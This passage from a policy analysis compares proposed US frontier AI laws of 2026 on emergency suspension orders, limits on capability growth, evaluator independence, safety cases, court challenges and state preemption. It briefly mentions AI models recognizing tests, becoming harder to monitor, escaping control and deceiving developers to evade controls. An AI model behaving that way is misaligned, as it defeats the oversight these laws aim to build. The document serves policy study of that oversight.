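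The Commerce Secretary has emergency power to suspend or restrict a model, including its development and internal use, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the model's benefits appear to outweigh its risks. The Secretary can limit the order to certain users or purposes. Unless the order says otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order, and can then go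 to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

*Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the July bill for telling officials about many incidents but letting them act only on large ones. Developers would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could suspend a model only if the possible harm was catastrophic. The bill partly makes up for this by letting officials demand a new assessment after an incident, which could produce the evidence for a suspension order.

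### A foreseeable and imminent risk, proved to a judge

Anthropic's draft would make a model harder to stop. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had said. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

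The meaning of "imminent" could decide many cases. A terrorist who gets useful advice from a model today might need a year to build a weapon, so the risk could be present long before the attack is close. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, the Supreme Court interpreted similar wording to require a threat that exists now, even if its effects might not be felt until later. A judge who read Anthropic's draft that way could stop the model before the terrorist finished the weapon, but probably not if the judge thought the disaster itself had to be close. This would matter most for a model whose weights the developer planned to publish, since the last chance to stop it might come years before the harm.

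FRONTIER reduces the problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be present, not the disaster. A developer could still argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless.

The high threshold for harm also limits the government's power to stop a model. A breach like the one at Hugging Face in July would probably not qualify by itself. The government could use it as evidence of what a more capable model might do, but it would then have to persuade a judge about the risk of a disaster that had never happened.

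Judges usually give agencies some leeway on technical questions. They ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave good reasons, rather than redo the science themselves. Without that leeway, a judge would have to decide, for example, whether a model's score on a biology test shows that the model could help a real terrorist. Judges do decide hard scientific questions in patent and product cases, but those cases often take years. A large developer could also afford more experts than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. CAISI's budget is $15 million, according to Third Way.

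Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. If the judge has to count a developer's lost sales, the possible deaths should count too. Hashim adds that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, partly because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

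There are still good reasons to involve a judge. The June controls showed that the executive branch could take a company's models out of use without a hearing, and an official could use safety as a pretext for punishing a company. A judge would have to hear both sides and explain the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. That fear is understandable after June but a poor basis for a rule that would protect every developer, including the least careful.

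Hashim says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, escaped models and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and would be revised. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

In June this year, Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. In July they gave the Commerce Secretary the power to act before going to court. A short order followed by a quick hearing seems better suited to an emergency, because a mistaken 45-day suspension is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release. That is less true if hospitals or power companies rely on the model, which is a reason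 to let the Secretary restrict some uses without suspending the model entirely.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

An emergency order requires officials to identify a model that looks dangerous. SAFE would also give CAISI some control over the pace of development. CAISI could make companies specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

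If the limit were a ninefold increase in effective computing power in a year, a developer that normally progressed at that rate would never have to slow down. One progressing twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, would reach the limit after six months and have to wait for the rest of the year. The government would have to prove only that growth had exceeded the limit, which may be easier than proving that a particular model was dangerous.

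The case for such a limit is that automated research might take a company from models it can control to models it can't before any outsider has tested them. A check before release would then come too late, because the most dangerous model might already be running inside the company.

The main difficulty is measurement. Even METR could not settle whether Anthropic's progress had doubled by July. Developers also can't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so they might break a capability limit by accident. Computing power is easier to measure, but limiting it would have the same weaknesses as a compute threshold.

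ITIF's objections to a ban on superintelligence apply here in a milder form, since slower progress delays the benefits and could help foreign rivals. Who sets the limit also matters. If CAISI could choose any limit, it could set one so low that it amounted to a pause Congress had never voted for. Companies choosing their own limits might pick ones they never expected to reach. Congress could avoid both problems by writing a maximum rate into the act and letting CAISI adjust it within a stated range, but it would first need a measure that people trusted.

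### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A judge or a Commerce Secretary can act only on the evidence they receive, much of which would come from evaluators. An evaluator who depends on a developer for future business has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on how to make audits more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The changes made auditors about 80% less likely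 to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Leniency is harder to detect in AI evaluators than in those auditors. A second team can check an auditor's reading by measuring the chimney again, but two honest evaluators can disagree about how much a model would help a terrorist. The way developers choose and pay evaluators therefore probably matters even more.

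FRONTIER lets a very large developer hire its own verifier, with safeguards. Commerce would license only verifiers that showed they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate a finding away before officials saw it. Officials could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first, much as the second team did in Gujarat. The bill also forbids payments that depend on the result of a separate annual audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework.

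A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a good remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its license for years.

Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, supports the bill because he wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" (quoted in Capitol Releases). Under the bill, the licensing office would provide almost all of that accountability.

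Anthropic's draft requires no licenses and would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Developers with a good reputation might pay for a stricter evaluator, but the developers who most need one would be the least likely to hire one.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies but would not depend on them for business. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also favored placing monitors inside AI companies, and called truly independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. But inspectors can grow close to the people they see every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, normally moves them after no more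 than seven years. Government evaluators may also face pressure from politicians, and CAISI would need a much larger budget to hire enough of them.

The Washington Examiner piece favors private verifiers because nobody can yet say when a model has been tested enough, and it argues that new tests must be built quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for basing its most important requirements on evaluation methods that nobody has developed yet. Competition among verifiers might produce better tests, but only if their customers want accurate results. Congress could reduce the customers' influence by having Commerce assign the verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers, an arrangement like the one the researchers used in Gujarat.

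### Safety cases

A developer that bears the burden of proof can try to meet it with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough, and the regulator decides whether to accept the explanation.

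Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments an AI developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it or its users try.
- The developer's controls would prevent one.
- The model could cause one but can be trusted not to.
- For much more capable systems, credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

Suppose a developer argues that three controls would stop a terrorist from using its model to make a weapon: the model refuses dangerous requests, a filter checks its answers, and staff investigate suspicious accounts. If each control has a 10% chance of failing against a skilled attacker, and the failures are independent, all three would fail only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if any attack that defeats one control also defeats the others, the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher. The developer therefore has to justify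 the assumption of independence in its safety case, and a good reviewer will try hard to disprove it.

Each argument also depends on evidence that is getting harder to obtain. Models now pass most quick biology tests, often recognize tests of their behavior, and are becoming harder to monitor. A careful developer might therefore be unable to write a convincing safety case for a model that is safe.

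Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the plane was already safe. An independent adviser had failed to correct them. An AI company that wants to release a model on schedule could easily make the same mistake, so a regulator needs staff who can find flaws in a safety case and the authority to reject it.

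### A 5 percent chance of disaster

Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a new model a week before the developer plans to release it. Her best estimate is a 5% chance that the model could give a small terrorist group the help it needs to kill thousands of people, but she thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20%. The chance of an actual disaster is lower, because a group would also have to try to use the model this way and succeed.

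If MONITOR were in force, the regulator could stop the release that day by withholding approval. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, and the wide uncertainty would count against the developer. The developer could offer stronger safeguards or more tests. The approval Hashim and colleagues describe is for release, so stopping the company from using the model internally might require a different power.

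Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could also block the model before release, and the government would test it before internal use as well. The result would depend on whether the government's standards allowed a 5% risk. Before those standards took effect, the Secretary would have to use the emergency power and argue that a 5% chance was a serious and immediate danger. That argument is plausible when thousands of lives are at stake, but the developer would dispute it.

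Under FRONTIER, the verifier would have to refer a model to the Secretary only if she judged that its precautions were inadequate and that the risk was imminent. If she reached both judgments on Monday, she would have to refer the matter by Thursday. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order before the planned release and replace it with a final one, stopping the model for up to 135 days without a renewal. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, where the argument would probably be about whether a 5% chance is a "material" risk, since the bill does not define "material". If the verifier thought the model's benefits outweighed the danger, she would not have to refer it, although the Secretary could still act.

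Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to prepare its own case and persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, because the evaluator's finding could not stop the model by itself. The developer could respond by citing the low end of her range. Federal judges can sometimes issue a temporary order within days, so a quick block might be possible. But with estimates this uncertain and the burden of proof on the government, the model would quite likely be available the following Monday. If the developer published the weights, a later government victory in court would achieve very little.

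These answers also depend on officials wanting to act. A Secretary who agreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax could ignore the referral under FRONTIER or decline to go to court under Anthropic's draft, and the model would be released. MONITOR would at least require someone to approve it. Under FRONTIER, Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order, but it might learn more from a written explanation each time the Secretary received a verifier's warning and decided not to issue an order.

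## Whether such a law would survive in court and alongside state law

A developer ordered to stop a model can ask a court to strike down the law behind the order, no matter who issues the order. If the developer won, the government could lose its power to stop the model in the middle of an emergency, so legislators have good reason to plan for a challenge when they write the bill.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US courts might treat licenses that developers would need before releasing a model and secrecy rules for dangerous AI research. Mark and Scher think both policies could survive in court if Congress drafts them carefully. Mark did most of the work, and MIRI, where Scher works, calls the study a starting point on a subject outside his team's expertise.

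How much evidence a court demands depends heavily on which right a law restricts. The government usually needs real evidence to defend a law that restricts speech. But when a law only regulates business, Congress may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", as the Supreme Court put it in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993).

### Code, weights and research as speech

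In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government license to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code, the version people write and read, to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the decision is not binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order that made a magazine remove a program for unlocking DVDs from its website, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

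Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the court in Bernstein's case denied it protection, but the court expressed no opinion on object code, so the question is more open than they suggest. A developer could also argue that restricting a model restricts what its users can write and read. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a chatbot company to assert its users' speech rights, but was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

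If a court followed *Corley*, a limit on computing power or a duty to protect weights would probably count as content-neutral. The government would then have to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. A rule against releasing models that explain how to make a pathogen is harder to defend, because it depends on the content of their output. A court might require the government to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that few laws pass.

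Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, and this kind of licensing raises a further problem. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the board and required a quick decision with prompt review by a judge. If a court treated releasing a model as speech, the government might have to prove that each refusal was justified, regardless of the act's own terms. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend because it gives the Commerce Secretary the burden of justifying an order. But *Freedman*'s rules do not apply to content-neutral permits, so MONITOR might survive if the regulator tested what models do rather than the content of their output.

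Research papers have the strongest protection. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information. The danger of a hydrogen bomb was already known, and Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for blocking publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. The part of MIRI's own treaty proposal that restricts research on algorithms would therefore be among the hardest to defend in an American court.

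Even disclosure laws can raise free speech problems, because they force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer might make the same argument against having to publish a safety framework. The state could answer that test results and incidents are facts about a product, and courts give governments more freedom to make companies disclose such facts.

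### Hearings and compensation

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the owner stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedures would reduce that risk, and the government's interests.

*Bell v. Burson* (1971) involved an uninsured clergyman whose car a child had hit with her bicycle. The state wanted to suspend his license without considering whether the accident was his fault, and the Court held that he was entitled to a hearing on that question first. But in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let the city seize and destroy spoiled poultry and hold the hearing afterwards. Mark and Scher expect judges to apply the same rule to a model that poses an imminent danger. FRONTIER's provisional order, with its quick hearing, seems to fit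 that precedent. Spoiled poultry can be identified by smell, but experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so a judge would probably want the hearing to come soon.

A developer must also have an existing entitlement to claim a right to a hearing. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it, because nothing had entitled him to a second year. Congress could apply the same reasoning by stating that no developer has a right to release a covered model before approval, and that each approval expires unless the regulator renews it. This would be harder to apply to models already on sale when the law takes effect.

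Mark and Scher do not discuss compensation. The government must pay for property it takes for public use, and sometimes when a regulation destroys most of a property's value. Courts consider the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment. A developer would therefore have a weak claim over a suspension of a few months, and a stronger one if officials seized the model's weights for the government's own use. If the government lost such a case, the law would normally remain in force, but the government might owe the cost of a frontier model.

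### Why broad wording became riskier

Broad wording helps a law cover systems nobody has built yet. For 40 years it also let agencies adapt, because under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions changed this. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency interpreted this to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for decisions of great economic and political importance, and held that the EPA didn't have it. Then in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges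 now decide for themselves what a statute means.

Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models is a major question. They conclude that no existing agency has the power to do it and that Congress must pass a new law. They also think relying on the Defense Production Act, as President Biden's 2023 order did, would be too risky, because Congress wrote that act to secure supplies for national defense, not to keep products off the market.

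The same problem could arise under a new law. If CAISI used the power over human oversight that the draft SAFE AI Act would give it to ban fully automated AI research, a developer could argue that Congress would have granted such a large power explicitly if it had meant to. A sentence in the act explicitly granting that power would largely answer this argument.

A law can therefore cover a broad range of AI systems while specifying what the agency may do to them. For example, an act could cover any AI system that poses a danger named in the act, however the system works, and list the agency's powers to require tests, restrict internal use, suspend training and block release. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, such as discretion to define a term. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. "Frontier model, as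 the Secretary defines it by rule" is therefore safer than a vague definition that officials and judges might read differently.

The FRONTIER Act is more cautious. It gives a new under secretary only "narrow" power to make rules and sets 180-day deadlines for three of them, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such limited power should be easy to defend in court, but it might leave the under secretary unable to respond to a danger Congress did not foresee.

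A stated purpose also helps a law meet a constitutional requirement. Congress can't hand over its power to legislate, so it must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has rarely found a law too vague to meet this requirement. In 2001 it accepted an instruction to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health", and in 2025 it upheld a federal telephone subsidy program against a similar challenge. A clause requiring the regulator to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models would probably be enough under current law.

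Even an agency with clear authority has to justify its rules. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, because officials had not properly explained the decision. An AI regulator would need evidence for each threshold it set and would need to keep that evidence current.

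The usual rulemaking procedure is slow. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days or more for public comment, and up to 90 days for a second review. If the agency wants to collect information from ten or more companies, the steps they list add up to 208 days, followed by a final review of about 60 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review and public comment. That would save months, but public comments reveal mistakes and help an agency build the record it needs in court. Congress could instead let urgent rules take effect immediately and require the agency to take comments afterward.

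### When findings persuade a court

Congress can state its evidence in the statute itself, as *findings*. A frontier AI bill in an earlier Congress, which would have created an AI safety review office, had a findings section near the start.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred an American group from teaching two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court relied partly on Congress's finding that any contribution to such an organisation helps it commit crimes. The government did not have to show that either organisation was about to attack. Mark and Scher consider the ruling useful for AI because the Court accepted a prediction of harm in a case about speech. The Court did so again in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to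 the US market. The government feared that China would use the app to collect Americans' data. TikTok called that unlikely, but the Court accepted the prediction as reasonable.

Judges do not always defer to legislators' evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies linking violent video games to aggression to defend its ban on selling them to children. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, partly because the studies showed only a correlation. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a federal abortion law but noted that some of Congress's findings were false, and said that judges must review the facts themselves when constitutional rights are at stake. Findings also can't give Congress a power it lacks. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), Congress had documented the economic cost of violence against women at length, but the Court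 held that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not let it create a federal right to sue attackers.

The government won *Holder* and the TikTok case on national security grounds, where judges are especially reluctant to second-guess officials. A law against AI-assisted bioweapons would benefit from those precedents, but Mark and Scher think some judges may find loss of control too abstract.

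Specific findings should therefore help more than general warnings. Congress could, for instance, describe the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face and quote developers' own published warnings, which the developers would find awkward to dispute in court. But findings about the models of 2026 may have little bearing on those of 2030, so Congress can require officials to make new findings each time they use a power, as FRONTIER does for final orders.

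### One national rule or fifty

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can set a *floor*, which lets states require more, or a *ceiling*, which does not.

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have left alone state laws on how people use or deploy the models. It would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards.

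The draft covered more than the state laws in some ways and less in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a "critical safety incident" would not have had to involve actual harm, so developers would have had to report some near misses that California's SB 53 leaves out. But the draft's definition left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, and companies with revenue of $50 million or less would not have counted as frontier developers. For three years, states apparently could not have filled that gap by regulating how those companies develop models.

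Later proposals, through October, still preempted state laws in some form. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempted state AI laws. Anthropic's leaked draft would have preempted the three states' frontier laws but not their child safety laws. It also would not have let the Commerce Department set safety standards, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, as saying that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

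After the election, the sponsors changed course. In November, Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling," according to her office, and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. By December, SAFE, MONITOR and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place.

The best argument for a ceiling is that developers train one model for the whole country. If California required a safeguard that changed the model itself, people in Texas would get it too, without having voted for anyone who chose it. Fifty sets of audits and reports would also cost a lot without a proportionate gain in safety. At the moment, though, only three states have frontier safety laws, and the laws are very similar. Companies can also challenge state laws that burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made this harder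 in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though most of the pork came from other states.

On the other side, CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches. If Congress overrode Illinois's audit requirement now, legislators would lose a chance to see whether such audits work before requiring them everywhere. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, argues that states have also protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled. A weak state rule could endanger people everywhere, but a federal floor would prevent that and still let states try stricter rules.

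An expiry date makes a ceiling less risky only if Congress keeps to it, and Congress has extended the learning period for spaceflight past its original expiry date. Three years is also a long time in AI, and if the federal standards proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

A floor also needs careful wording. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag, but federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. The Supreme Court held that the federal rule blocked her lawsuit, even though Congress had included a clause preserving such claims. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug warning label that federal officials had approved. To avoid the same uncertainty, an AI act should specify whether a state can suspend a model that the federal regulator has cleared.

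### How other legal systems differ

Some of these obstacles are specific to the United States. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. They can declare that it violates human rights, but the act stays in force unless Parliament or a minister changes it. The courts can quash a minister's regulations if the act does not authorise them, so clear delegation matters in Britain too.

The European Union's AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI, so the EU has largely chosen a single set of rules, which Congress is still debating. EU courts can annul laws, and they require restrictions on business and property to be proportionate. But they give legislators more freedom to act before the science is settled. In a 2002 case brought by Pfizer, an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though scientists had not proved that it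 endangered people. The court said the EU could act on incomplete evidence, but not on a purely hypothetical risk.
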